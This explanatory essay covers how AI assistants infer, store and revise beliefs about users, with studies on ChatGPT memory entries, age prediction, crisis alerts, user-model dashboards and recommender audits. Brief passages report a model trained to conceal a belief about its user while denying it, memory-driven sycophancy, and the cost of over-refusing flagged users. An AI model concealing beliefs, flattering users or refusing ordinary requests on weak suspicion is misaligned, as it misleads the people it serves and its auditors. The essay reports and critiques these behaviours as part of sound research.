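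Adding questions to corrections raised the test scores by only 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points. The questions helped mainly during learning, by preventing mistakes that users would otherwise have had to correct.

Liang and colleagues also prove that a system that updates after its first error makes at most about one mistake per change of preference when requests are unambiguous. The proof assumes that the user reveals the right action after that error. The simulated shoppers did this well because a program named the exact feature that made a product unsuitable. Mara's corrections would probably come later and be much less specific.

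### Asking now for later tasks

A question can be worth asking even if it wouldn't pay for itself on any single task. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, give the example of a preference that costs 0.15 to ask about and improves each relevant task by 0.05. An assistant that considers only the current task will never ask, because it always expects to lose 0.10. But four uses bring a total gain of 0.20, which more than covers the cost. The value of asking is

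*expected gains over future tasks* − *cost of asking and of disclosing the answer*

Their system estimates the gains by solving sample tasks with and without the missing preference, then multiplying the difference by how often it expects such tasks to come up. They call this active preference acquisition. They tested it on 180 simulated users, each with 27 attributes, such as a preferred seat or hotel budget. The tasks included booking travel, shopping and scheduling meetings. Each task was scored from 0 to 1, and the net score was the total minus penalties for asking and disclosure.

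| Policy over ten tasks | Questions asked | Net score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 0 | 6.29 |
| Ask everything | 13.5 | 4.92 |
| Ask what a language model considers most important | 11.3 | 5.63 |
| Ask if the current task justifies it | 2.0 | 6.66 |
| Ask if future tasks justify it | 3.7 | 6.76 |
| Planner that knows the answers and the future | 2.1 | 7.06 |

Asking about everything was worse than asking nothing, and so was using a language model to choose what was most worth knowing. Its questions included every irrelevant detail in the test, such as a favourite colour.

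Counting future tasks when deciding whether to ask gave a small advantage over counting only the current one, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The advantage was clearer over 20 tasks. By then, with a limit on the penalty for each interruption, 34.4% of the preferences worth asking about were worth it only because they would be used repeatedly. The system that counted future tasks learned 80.3% of these, while the one that counted only the current task learned 5.1%. Among users who had such preferences, counting future tasks raised the net score by 0.26, a significant difference.

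The system still asked too many questions. The planner with access to the future asked about only 44.9% of these preferences. It never asked before the first task that needed the answer, partly because Wang and colleagues had it wait when waiting had no downside. Mara's assistant can therefore consider how useful her answer would be over the coming year and still wait to ask until she next needs code.

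These results come from a small model, Qwen3-8B, and simulated users who always gave usable answers unless they refused. The balance between asking and guessing also depends on an invented penalty for each question, which would vary from person to person.

### Testing a conclusion before storing it

An assistant can also hold back when it writes to memory. The buffer of unconfirmed readings keeps tentative conclusions out of the profile. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (Yoon, Kim and Kim, 2026) instead describes checking a conclusion against the user's whole record before storing it.

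The assistant has to fill in details that a user leaves out. For example, someone who has booked a cheap restaurant, visited a free attraction and rented a compact car asks for a flight without naming a class. The record contains nothing about flights, but economy is a sensible guess.

After each session, a language model proposes a description of the user's preferences. A verifier checks whether the description is supported by the record, general enough to reuse, specific enough to act on, and consistent with the user's behaviour over time. If the description fails, the verifier explains why and the model tries again, up to five times.

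Yoon and colleagues built 4,695 test cases from 459 histories, which averaged about 15 sessions each. When the request gave no clues of its own, the method scored 60.6 out of 100 on average across five models, compared with 35.3 for models that received the full history. In a smaller comparison of three models, the verifier made most of the difference:

| What the assistant received | Score |
|---|---|
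| Full history | 29.7 |
| A description nobody checked | 21.5 |
| A description revised five times without checking | 13.4 |
| A description revised up to five times with checking | 57.9 |

Rewriting an unchecked description made it worse, which is a warning for any assistant that repeatedly summarises its own notes.

The test is easier than Mara's case in that each user had a stable preference and the researchers ensured that the evidence for it always outnumbered the evidence against it. Even so, the method scored only 32.3 when the missing detail had never appeared in the history, as with the flight class. An assistant with that record should usually ask which class to book, since the question takes a few seconds and the wrong ticket may be expensive to change.

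### When one kind of error is much worse

The same approach applies when an assistant suspects that a user is a minor, is in crisis or intends to hurt someone. A false alarm and a missed case can differ enormously in how much harm they do, and what the assistant suspects may be rare.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of 45, which is strong evidence. The table shows what would happen among a million users. All its numbers are invented.

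| | Minors registered as adults | Users in crisis | Users planning to hurt someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 50,000 | 2,000 | 100 |
| Real cases the detector flags | 45,000 | 1,800 | 90 |
| Other users it flags | 19,000 | 19,960 | 19,998 |
| Chance that a flag is right | 70% | 8% | 0.4% |

The evidence is equally strong in each column, but the base rate, meaning how common the real cases are, changes what it implies.

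An 8% chance of a crisis can justify showing someone a helpline number. If failing to show it to someone in crisis is 50 times as bad as showing it to someone who doesn't need it, showing it is justified once the chance of a crisis exceeds about 2%. Calling the police or a parent needs much stronger evidence, because a mistake could do serious harm. If the assistant refused ordinary requests from everyone flagged as dangerous, more than 99% of the people it refused would have planned no harm.

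### Guessing a user's age

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction for ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says the system uses a person's stated age, how long the account has existed, when the person is active and how usage changes over time. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a person discusses. Most of these signals are ambiguous. For example, a 17-year-old student and a 19-year-old student may both ask about essays at midnight.

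When the system's estimate of a user's age is uncertain, it defaults to the under-18 experience, which limits content such as graphic violence and sexual roleplay. This follows from the threshold rule if treating a minor as an adult is sufficiently worse than restricting an adult. If it is nine times as bad, for example, the system should apply the restrictions whenever the chance that the user is a minor exceeds 10%.

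An adult can appeal by sending a live selfie or a government ID to Persona, an outside company. OpenAI says Persona deletes these within seven days. OpenAI also says it stops running age predictions on an account once the user has verified their age. The appeal makes a wrong guess less harmful, but an adult has to give up some privacy to use it. If an adult doesn't verify their age, a later prediction can still move their account into the teen experience.

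ChatGPT's age-detection system makes both errors. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system classed minors as adults 12% of the time. At that rate, it would miss 6,000 of the 50,000 minors in the invented example. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults whom the system put in teen mode, some of whom worried that getting out would compromise their privacy.

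More recent tests suggest that the system can also overlook very clear evidence. For Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers registered accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds and then told ChatGPT that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this, but over many days of testing the accounts never switched to the teen experience. Few adults would say they were 13, so the statement should count for far more than the time of day, even though people sometimes joke about their age and the testers' other behaviour may have looked adult. If missing a minor is nine times as bad as restricting an adult, such a statement should easily pass the threshold.

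### Recognising a crisis

The institute, part of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, also tested how ChatGPT responds to users in distress. Psychiatrists decided in advance which messages called for a helpline or other professional help. After the teen version launched in August 2026, ChatGPT failed to offer such help in more than a quarter of those cases.

Parents who link their account to their child's can receive an alert about signs of serious danger. The institute's testers created more than a dozen new linked accounts and used them to explicitly describe suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. None produced an alert. Two accounts that testers used for weeks produced four alerts in total, so the institute concluded that alerts seem to depend more on accumulated history than on the severity of what a teen says.

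That conclusion is uncertain. OpenAI told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and some of the new accounts hadn't been linked that long. Others had, but four alerts are too few to show what triggers an alert.

If the institute is right, the system is treating clear evidence as if it were ambiguous. Waiting for repetition makes sense when each observation is weak, as with Mara's requests, but a direct statement that someone plans to end their life has few innocent explanations, and delay could be fatal.

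Telling a parent is still a more serious step than showing a helpline number. One of the institute's fictional teenagers lived with an abusive father, and an alert could have put a real child in her position in more danger. An assistant can offer immediate help on weak evidence but require stronger evidence, or a human check, before it contacts anyone else.

### Published rules on claims and intent

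Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, when the model can't verify what a user says, it should imagine everyone who might plausibly send that message and choose the response that would be best for the whole group. It should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, because the harm would be so great, but it can grant others even if most senders have bad intentions, because they could do little damage.

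This is the threshold rule applied to a population. If helping an honest user brings a benefit *U* and helping a malicious one does harm *H*, the model should refuse when the share of malicious senders exceeds *U*/(*U* + *H*). Refusing because one sender in a million is malicious makes sense only if the harm is at least about a million times the benefit.

The constitution also allows context and stated reasons to change how Claude responds. Claude can say more about maximum doses when it has good evidence that the person is a doctor, while remembering that people sometimes pose as doctors to get around its rules. A stated plan to steal or hurt someone can justify refusing an otherwise ordinary request, but Claude shouldn't assume bad intent on thin evidence.

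OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. In the first version, from 2024, OpenAI told models to assume the best intentions. In one example, the model refuses to give tips for getting away with shoplifting, but tells someone who says they own a shop which methods to watch for. A thief could also claim to own a shop, and OpenAI accepted that risk.

An unverified claim is evidence only to the extent that honest people are more likely to make it than dishonest ones. Once people learn that saying "I own a shop" gets an answer, more thieves will say it, and the claim will become weaker evidence. Models can accept such claims when a lie would do little harm, but not when it would give someone access to something very dangerous.

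The companies differ more on age. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* commits the company to giving users the under-18 experience when it lacks confidence or information about their age. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should adapt when there are signs that a user is a minor, but should not make unfounded assumptions from inconclusive signs. The products may explain part of the difference, since ChatGPT admits users from 13 and Anthropic requires users of its own Claude app to be adults. Weak evidence that a user is a minor is less convincing when fewer users are minors.

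### Should suspicion carry over?

Persistent memory makes it possible for something suspicious in one conversation to affect how an assistant treats the user in the next.

The main argument for carrying suspicion from one conversation to the next is that some dangers are visible only across conversations. Someone could split a harmful project into harmless-looking questions and ask each in a new chat. Suppose one user in 10,000 has such a plan, and each of three questions is ten times as likely to come from a user with such a plan as from one without. One question raises the probability of a plan to only about 0.1%, but three independent ones raise it to about 9%. An assistant that forgets after each chat would stay at about 0.1%. Signs of a developing crisis can also be too weak to notice in any single conversation.

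The main argument against adding up signals across chats is that they often aren't independent. A crime novelist may ask about poisons in ten chats because of one book. If the assistant counts each chat separately, it will become increasingly certain that an innocent person is dangerous.

A wrong suspicion is hard to correct. A novelist may not know that the assistant suspects her, so she has no reason to mention her book. If the assistant starts refusing her questions, it loses the conversations that could have cleared her. People with suicidal thoughts may stop talking about them if they fear that every mention will affect later conversations. A determined wrongdoer can escape the suspicion by opening a new account.

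The case for remembering is strongest when the possible harm is severe and separate requests combine into something dangerous, and much weaker for a single odd remark. When an assistant does remember something from an earlier conversation, it should keep what the user asked and when, not just a label such as "possible hacker". If Mara once asked how to get into a colleague's account, that could be relevant when she next asks about someone else's password, but it shouldn't affect how the assistant helps her set up a database.

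## Auditing the record: what the assistant has written down

To check what an assistant has written about someone, an auditor has to go through the record entry by entry. For each entry, the audit should establish its source, its date, whether the user said it or the system inferred it, how sure the system is, and whether it is true. For the line "Prefers code without explanation" in Mara's profile, the answers would be:

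| What to establish | Answer for Mara's entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Three requests in one conversation |
| Date | Her first evening |
| Stated or inferred | She stated what she wanted that evening, and the assistant inferred a general preference |
| Confidence | 0.67, if the evening counts as one observation |
| Truth | Unknown |

The line contains none of this. The company could supply the first four answers if its system had kept them, but the last has to come from Mara or from what she does later. Even if a user did say something, it may not be true, because people joke and change their minds.

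An auditor can check the assistant's confidence by asking users which of its entries are true. Of 300 entries held at 0.67, about 200 should be true. If only 120 are, the assistant is overconfident. A single wrong entry doesn't show this. If Mara turns out to like explanations, 0.67 may still have been the right probability, because beliefs held at that level should be wrong a third of the time.

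### The study of 2,050 memory entries

Much of what outsiders know about real memory entries comes from people who gave researchers their chat histories. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 entries that ChatGPT had written about 65 regular users, mostly in the United States and Europe. Another 15 donors had no entries. The 80 donors came from a group of 300 whose histories Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected between July 2025 and January 2026 for *Bowling with ChatGPT*.

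That was before OpenAI rebuilt ChatGPT's memory. The entries are saved memories, the separate notes that the first memory feature kept, so the results don't describe the prose profile that dreaming now writes.

Only 84 entries (4%) followed a message with an explicit request, such as "remember" or "save". ChatGPT wrote the other 96% without one. A keyword search can miss requests that are worded differently, but *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found nearly the same share, 95%, in 7,051 entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Its search covered several languages and allowed for misspellings.

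These results qualify OpenAI's statement that saved memories rely on strong cues. The first system could well have saved a note about Mara's evening after all. It was still selective, since only about 9% of users' messages led to an entry, even in the conversations that produced entries.

Saving a memory without a request can be helpful, because someone who mentions being vegetarian may be glad the assistant remembers it. But it also means users often don't know there is anything to check. When Zaman and Hoque tried ChatGPT themselves, its "memory updated" notice didn't appear every time it saved something.

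Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o label the entries by content. It labelled 52% of them psychological, meaning that they mentioned a mental state such as a desire, an intention, an emotion or a belief. Desires include ordinary preferences and goals, so "Prefers code without explanation" would count as psychological. Desires appeared in 73% of the psychological entries and emotions in 14%. An October 2026 post on X, which appears in Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026), exaggerated when it called the entries a secret psychological profile of every user.

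The sensitive entries are a better reason for concern. GPT-4o placed 7% of entries in the categories that European law protects most strictly, such as health, religion and political opinions. More than half of the participants had at least one such entry, although OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive details proactively. The exact shares are uncertain, because GPT-4o agreed with human annotators on only 74% of these legal labels.

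Zaman and Hoque argue that ChatGPT also turns passing symptoms into lasting traits. In one example, which they altered to protect the user, a question about a cough became a note that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". Without a date, such a note could mislead the assistant long after the cough has gone. The paper's figures don't show how often this happens. Symptoms were the main disclosure in 16% of the conversations that revealed health information but in only 4% of the corresponding memory entries, so ChatGPT may have left many symptoms out.

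Some entries concern people who never used the account. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella had a language model label 12,112 entries, apparently from the same 766 users. The model labelled 5.8% of them as containing identifying details about other people, such as children's names or a spouse's employer. These people probably don't know the entries exist, so they can't check them. Entries that are harmless alone can also identify someone when combined, as a city, an employer and a job title often do, so an auditor should read the whole record as well as each line.

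### Grounded is not the same as true

Dash and colleagues measured how well the entries matched what users had written. By one measure, the average share of an entry's words that also appeared in the user's context, the result depended heavily on how much context they included:

| Context compared with the entry | Overlap |
|---|---|
| The message that triggered it | 47% |
| All the user's messages so far in that conversation | 63% |
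| The same, plus earlier memories from that conversation | 70% |
| The same, plus memories from past conversations | 84% |

The paper's summary uses the last figure to conclude that 84% of entries are directly grounded in what users wrote. But this context includes memories that ChatGPT had written, so one mistaken entry can make the next look well supported. An entry can also share words with the context without meaning the same thing.

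GPT-4o then judged whether each entry followed from the fullest context. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the low ratings were unfair, because the information came from uploaded files that GPT-4o didn't have. Other low-rated entries went beyond the evidence. For example, one user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. That is probably true, but the user could have been choosing music for a friend.

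The judge's ratings measure whether the text supports an entry, and the researchers didn't check whether users thought the entries were true. The entry about Mara would probably pass as a paraphrase, since she asked for code without explanation three times. It would still be wrong if she asked only because of her deadline.

Dash and colleagues also tried to prevent sensitive entries by rewriting questions before users send them. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a general question about strategies for quitting. In a test on about 36 questions, GPT-4o judged that nearly all the rewritten versions revealed less about the user. But the rewriting also removes evidence the assistant may need to give good advice.

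### What users can see and correct

ChatGPT users can now read a memory summary, which OpenAI describes as a high-level view. It can leave out minor details, anything that doesn't suit a summary, and information from sources that ChatGPT doesn't list individually. Even if Mara's summary doesn't include the line about bare code, that line may still affect the answers she gets. Below some replies, ChatGPT also lists sources such as a past chat or an email. This list would help her find where a belief about her came from, but it can be incomplete too.

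Mara can type a correction or highlight a line and correct it. She can also select "Don't mention this again", which makes ChatGPT refer to the information less often but doesn't delete its source.

ChatGPT's older list of saved memories was easier to audit than the new memory summary because each entry stood alone. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one user objects to the change because they had relied on the list to configure ChatGPT. Some users can still switch back. Zaman and Hoque report that, to their knowledge, ChatGPT's data export no longer includes memory entries. If so, researchers have lost more than users, because they can't repeat these studies in the same way on the new system.

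Claude has moved in the opposite direction, from a summary to an itemised record. Users can read, edit or delete each topic, and Anthropic includes all memory data in exports. A correction applies to every later conversation. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a company's old name, which the user has to fix in only one file. If users allow Claude to remember sensitive topics, it shows a notice each time it saves one. Anthropic doesn't mention any label that would show Mara whether a topic came from something she said or from Claude's inference.

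Google began rolling out a memory summary for Gemini in November 2026. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) says users can edit and delete what it shows. It is officially for adults in the United States with a Google AI plan, though it also worked on a free account elsewhere. *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you* (Ellis, 2026) says the summary lets people check "exactly what Gemini knows". *Google is upgrading Gemini with Memory summary* (Davies, 2026) more cautiously calls it a snapshot of what Gemini remembers from conversations. Gemini can also draw on a user's email, photos and searches, so a summary of conversations might not cover everything.

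Gemini users can also write entries themselves, such as "I don't own a car", and Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains how to edit or delete them. These entries are the easiest to audit because the user knows where they came from.

### What survives deletion

Deleting a chat doesn't always delete what the assistant learned from it. ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chats, so a saved memory remains until the user deletes it. OpenAI may keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days. If a user turns off the setting that lets ChatGPT refer to past chats, OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT remembered from them for deletion within 30 days. OpenAI gives no deadline for deleting information that dreaming derived from a single deleted chat, and says only that deletions and memory updates can take time.

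Claude's memory entries also last longer than the conversations they came from. They remain until the user deletes them, unless an organisation has set a time limit that covers memory.

If Mara deletes her first chat, she may therefore remove the evidence that all three requests came on one evening while leaving the conclusion in place. If she deletes the conclusion and keeps the chat, a background process could draw the same conclusion from it again. OpenAI advises users to delete both, along with any copies in files and connected apps. A system could avoid repeating the conclusion by recording that Mara rejected it, but then it would have to keep a note about something she wanted deleted.

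### Scrutable user models

In the 1990s the computer scientist Judy Kay, at the University of Sydney, developed the idea of a scrutable user model, which lets people examine what a program believes about them, see why, and contest it. Her toolkit, um, listed the evidence for each belief and recorded the source of each item, such as the user's own statement, an observation of their behavior, or a stereotype. It weighed the evidence only when a program needed an answer.

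For Mara, the list would show three requests on one evening and any later "why?" questions. If she objected to the belief, the list would also include her objection as new evidence, and an auditor could see what had changed and why. Overwriting a line in a profile loses this history. HabitusMem revives part of Kay's idea by recording claims, evidence, scope and status.

People tend to like such tools, but many don't know about them or don't use them to change anything. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2019, 74% of American Facebook users hadn't known that the site kept a list of their interests and traits. About a quarter said the list described them badly.

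In 2021 Florian Farke and colleagues showed 153 people My Activity, the page where Google lets users review and delete records of what they have done. Afterwards, people were less worried about data collection, and only 25% intended to change any setting or behaviour. A page like this can therefore increase trust without leading to many corrections.

Corrections don't always help. In 2007, Jae-wook Ahn and colleagues let people edit the interest profiles that a news service used to personalise its recommendations. People valued the control, but their edits could make the recommendations worse, perhaps because the effects of a change were hard to predict.

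These studies concern advertising, activity records and news. People may take more interest in what an assistant has written about them, but a company still shouldn't treat an uncorrected entry as a confirmed one. Mara may have read the line about bare code and agreed with it, or she may never have opened the page.

Showing users a belief when it affects an answer would probably work better than waiting for them to check the record. Zaman and Hoque propose a small notice in the chat whenever the assistant saves something about health, with buttons to undo or edit it. An assistant could also show a notice when it uses a belief, telling Mara, for example, that it left out the explanation because of a note from her first evening. Notices on every answer would soon become annoying, so the assistant should show them only for uncertain beliefs that noticeably change the answer.

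### Reading what the assistant never wrote down

Even a complete written record would leave out anything about the user that is only implicit in the assistant's processing. In 2024 Yida Chen, Fernanda Viégas and colleagues built a dashboard that displayed a chatbot's unstated estimates of its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

They used linear probes, like those that recovered users' preferences from the models in the flight experiment. For each category, such as "college-educated", a probe calculates

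*P*(category) = 1/(1 + e^(−*w*·*x*))

Here *x* is a list of numbers describing the model's internal activity, and *w* is a list of weights that the probe learned from conversations with invented users whose attributes were known. The product *w*·*x* is the sum of each number times its weight. A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, and a sum of 2 gives 0.88.

The dashboard showed these estimates beside the chat and let people change them. Changing an estimate shifted the model's internal activity to match, so the chatbot answered as though the user were, for example, wealthier. The 19 people who tried it generally appreciated seeing the estimates, which helped them notice biased answers and made them feel more in control.

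Later work suggests that users can't always correct this picture by saying who they are. In 2025 Vera Neplenbroek, Arianna Bisazza and Raquel Fernández gave models conversations containing stereotypical cues about the user. For several demographic groups, the models' internal picture still followed the stereotype after the user said they belonged to a different group. The researchers reduced the problem by shifting the models' internal activity towards the group the user had named.

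Asking the assistant what it believes may not reveal such a picture. Also in 2025, Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained a model to answer as if it knew the user was a woman while denying that it knew. Auditors could often uncover the belief with other techniques, including some that examined the model's internal activity. A model's denial therefore doesn't prove that it lacks a belief. Because the researchers trained the model to do this, the study doesn't show that ordinary assistants conceal beliefs.

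Probes detect only the attributes their designers chose to look for. A reading of 80% is the probe's confidence, which may differ from how strongly the assistant would act on the belief. Auditors also need access to the model's internals, which outsiders generally don't have for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

The model also rebuilds this picture from its input in each conversation. If Mara corrected it on a dashboard, the correction would be gone in her next chat unless the assistant had saved it to persistent memory.

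### The right to correct a probability

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, which can include judgements as well as facts. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data. By this standard, almost every memory entry in an identifiable person's account is personal data, including those GPT-4o didn't label as such.

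In 2022 the court also ruled that data can count as sensitive if it reveals a sensitive trait indirectly. A note that someone wants halal recipes could therefore qualify.

The GDPR gives people a right of access to their data, which includes a copy and, where the data didn't come from them, any available information about its source. They can have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, and in some circumstances they can have data erased or object to its use. These rights clearly matter for a stored profile, but it is much less clear how they would apply to a fleeting, unrecorded pattern in a model's internal activity.

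Correcting an inference is harder than correcting a fact. If Mara's profile lists the wrong city, she can supply the right one. If it lists "prefers code without explanation" and she doesn't, she can reasonably call that inaccurate too. But if it gives a 67% chance that she prefers code without explanation, that estimate isn't false just because she likes explanations, since it allowed a 33% chance that she did.

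European regulators discussed a similar case in guidelines adopted in 2018. A computer at a doctor's surgery places a patient in a group likely to develop heart disease. Even if he never develops it, the classification may still have been accurate, because it described only a risk. The regulators said he should still be able to add a statement to his record, for example that a more advanced test had put him at lower risk.

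This creates an awkward incentive, because recording doubt makes an assistant's beliefs more honest but also harder to challenge as inaccurate. In 2019 the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued that data-protection law gives people too little control over inferences about them, and proposed a "right to reasonable inferences". A company making a high-risk inference would have to explain why its data was relevant and its method reliable, and people could challenge the result.

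Mara would help the assistant most by correcting its evidence. If she says she was on a deadline, and the deadline would have made either kind of user ask for bare code, her request that evening no longer favours either reading. The probability that she prefers bare code returns from 0.67 to 0.50. If she adds that she usually likes explanations, and people who do are 20 times as likely to say so as people who don't, it falls to about 0.05.

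The assistant still shouldn't set the probability to zero, since Mara's tastes could change. It should also revisit anything it based on the old belief, such as a description of her as an experienced developer. Whatever probability it assigns, it should start including explanations immediately, because she is entitled to decide how it answers her.

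## Auditing behaviour: whether the assistant revises its beliefs

Mara has corrected the line about bare code, and her memory summary no longer mentions it. Her assistant may still leave out explanations. It could have another note based on the old one, such as the description of her as an experienced developer, or it could find the chat from her first evening when it searches her history. An auditor has to look at the assistant's answers to learn whether it has revised its belief.

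An old belief can keep influencing answers even when the assistant also has the correction. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models with questions about simulated users whose preferences had changed. The small model Qwen3-8B was right 53% of the time when the memory system Mem0 retrieved only the new preference, but 26% of the time when Mem0 retrieved both the old and the new one. The two groups contained different questions, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

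Models in the *STALE* tests could recognise an outdated belief and still rely on it, so asking the assistant what it believes isn't enough either. Asking it to reconsider can make its answers less accurate. When Xiang and colleagues followed answers with "Are you sure?", average accuracy fell by 10 to 28 points, depending on how the model received its memories.

An auditor can test behaviour by swapping the order of the evidence, planting a false first impression, switching memory off, or comparing the assistant's stated confidence with what later proves true.

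### Swapping the order

If a trait is fixed, the order of the evidence shouldn't affect the assistant's final beliefs about it. To test this, the auditor opens two new accounts and gives both the same conversations in opposite orders. One gets Mara's hurried evening followed by two unhurried "why does this work?" conversations, and the other gets those two conversations first. Both then receive the same new coding requests, and the auditor compares how often each account's answers include an explanation.

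The main confound is that the assistant may give recent evidence more weight in case tastes change. The direction of the difference helps distinguish this from lock-in. An assistant that favours recent evidence will explain more when the "why?" questions came last. If it explains less in that order, the hurried evening is having more influence because it came first, which changing tastes can't justify.

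A language model's answers also vary by chance. Running several accounts with the evidence in the same order shows how much variation to expect from chance alone.

### Planting a false start

To measure recovery time, the auditor gives one account a first session that misleads the assistant about a trait, and another account an equally long session that reveals nothing about that trait. Both accounts then receive the same evidence against the false impression. Recovery time is the number of observations it takes for the assistant's answers on the two accounts to match. The auditor compares it with an ideal learner's recovery time.

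The main confound is that the assistant may follow the latest instruction without revising its belief. If the test user keeps writing "please explain", almost any assistant will explain. The auditor therefore has to measure recovery with neutral requests in new conversations.

### How quickly YouTube forgot

The closest precedent comes from recommender systems. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, had browsing records from 87,988 people in the United States. They built bots that logged in to YouTube and watched the videos a real person had watched. Several bots could first copy the same person's history, so that YouTube had the same evidence about each, and then behave differently.

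For the forgetting experiment, the researchers chose 44 people who had watched a lot of far-right content. Some bots copied 30 videos from a person's history and others copied 120. The bots then switched to the history of someone who watched mostly moderate content. At each step the researchers recorded YouTube's sidebar and homepage recommendations and scored them by the political leaning of their channels. They ran each case three times, and the bots watched 45,435 videos in total.

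Within roughly 30 videos of the switch, the sidebar looked like that of a person who had never watched far-right content. The homepage's average leaning also became neutral after about 30 videos, but a few far-right videos kept appearing until the end of the 90 videos in that comparison. A longer far-right history slowed the homepage's adjustment but not the sidebar's.

These results are evidence against strong lock-in, since YouTube largely stopped basing recommendations on an old preference once the bots' viewing contradicted it. The sidebar results are weaker evidence because those recommendations probably depend heavily on the video that is playing. Homepage recommendations are made without a current video, so they are likely to be a better guide to what the system has inferred about the person.

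The homepage's slower change isn't necessarily lock-in either, because a history of 120 videos is stronger evidence than one of 30, and an ideal learner would also take longer to revise a belief based on it. The few remaining far-right videos could reflect an outdated belief or a reasonable allowance for the chance that the person's old interest will return. The experiment can't settle this because nobody knows what an ideal recommender would have shown.

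The bots also watched moderate videos regardless of what YouTube recommended. A real person who chose only from the recommendations might not have watched enough moderate videos to reveal a change of taste. Another experiment in the paper partly addresses this. For each of 125 people, four bots watched the first 60 videos in that person's history. One bot then kept following the history, while the other three chose only from YouTube's recommendations. Those three watched less partisan content on average, and the difference was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. YouTube's recommendations therefore didn't confine these accounts to the kind of videos they had watched before.

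### Interests that returned on TikTok

In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) audited TikTok's mobile app by copying one account's viewing history into several new accounts. They ran five experiments each on cooking, fitness and sports betting. They first used an account to search for the topic and watch 25 of the results. They then went through 200 recommended videos, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest.

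Copies of that account went through another 200 videos. Some skipped every video on the topic, while others watched those videos and then marked them "Not Interested". Both signals reduced unwanted content. The "Not Interested" button usually worked better, but TikTok puts it in a menu that many users may never open.

For the last 200 videos, some accounts stopped signalling disinterest and started watching the topic again. Many of their feeds filled with it once more, especially for cooking and fitness. TikTok may have kept the old belief and merely stopped acting on it, or it may have responded only to the new watching, as a system with no memory of the earlier interest might have. Telling these apart would require an account that started watching the topic for the first time at that point, and none of the comparison accounts did this.

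### What a feedback button changes

A person can also try to correct a system directly. Ricks and McCrosky (2022) tested YouTube's feedback buttons in *Does This Button Work?*, a report for Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. The test drew on 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension.

In Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, the extension randomly assigned people to six groups. Five groups saw a "Stop Recommending" button. In four of these, pressing it sent YouTube one of its own feedback signals, and in the fifth, the placebo group, it did nothing. The sixth group had no button. Between December 2021 and June 2022, 6,147 people rejected 30,314 videos. Research assistants then compared 44,434 pairs of a rejected video and a later recommendation, and judged whether the two were too similar.

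| Signal sent to YouTube | Pairs judged too similar | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None (placebo) | 39% | – |
| Not interested | 35% | 11% |
| Dislike | 35% | 12% |
| Remove from watch history | 28% | 29% |
| Don't recommend channel | about 22% | 43% |

The last column comes from Mozilla, and most of the middle one from Tubefilter (2022). The 22% follows from the other figures. Tubefilter describes the 39% as a share of participants, but Mozilla's measure is a share of video pairs. The results cover pairs with a high risk of being too similar, so they don't mean that 39% of all recommendations were unwanted.

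The placebo group makes this a stronger test than asking people whether the buttons work. Someone who rejects a video may also start watching different things, which can change the recommendations even if the button does nothing. People in the placebo group pressed the same button, so the difference between the groups shows the effect of the signal itself.

The buttons had some effect, but even the best one prevented fewer than half of the unwanted recommendations. This may or may not be a failure to revise a belief, because someone who rejects a video may dislike only that video, the channel or the whole subject. YouTube told Gizmodo that its controls don't filter out entire topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. Mozilla acknowledges that one rejection may not justify removing a topic for good, and that people's later viewing may have justified some of the recommendations.

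An assistant's correction button could get the same kind of test, but only with informed consent, because the placebo group's corrections would do nothing.

### Switching memory off

The auditor can also send the same requests with memory on and off, and measure how much the answers differ. This shows whether memory affects the answers, but not whether the assistant's beliefs about the person are wrong. Accurate beliefs should also change some answers; for example, a vegetarian should get different recipes when memory is on.

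Most published comparisons of this kind measure sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. In memory-induced sycophancy, the pressure to agree comes from a stored belief or trait that the new request may not mention.

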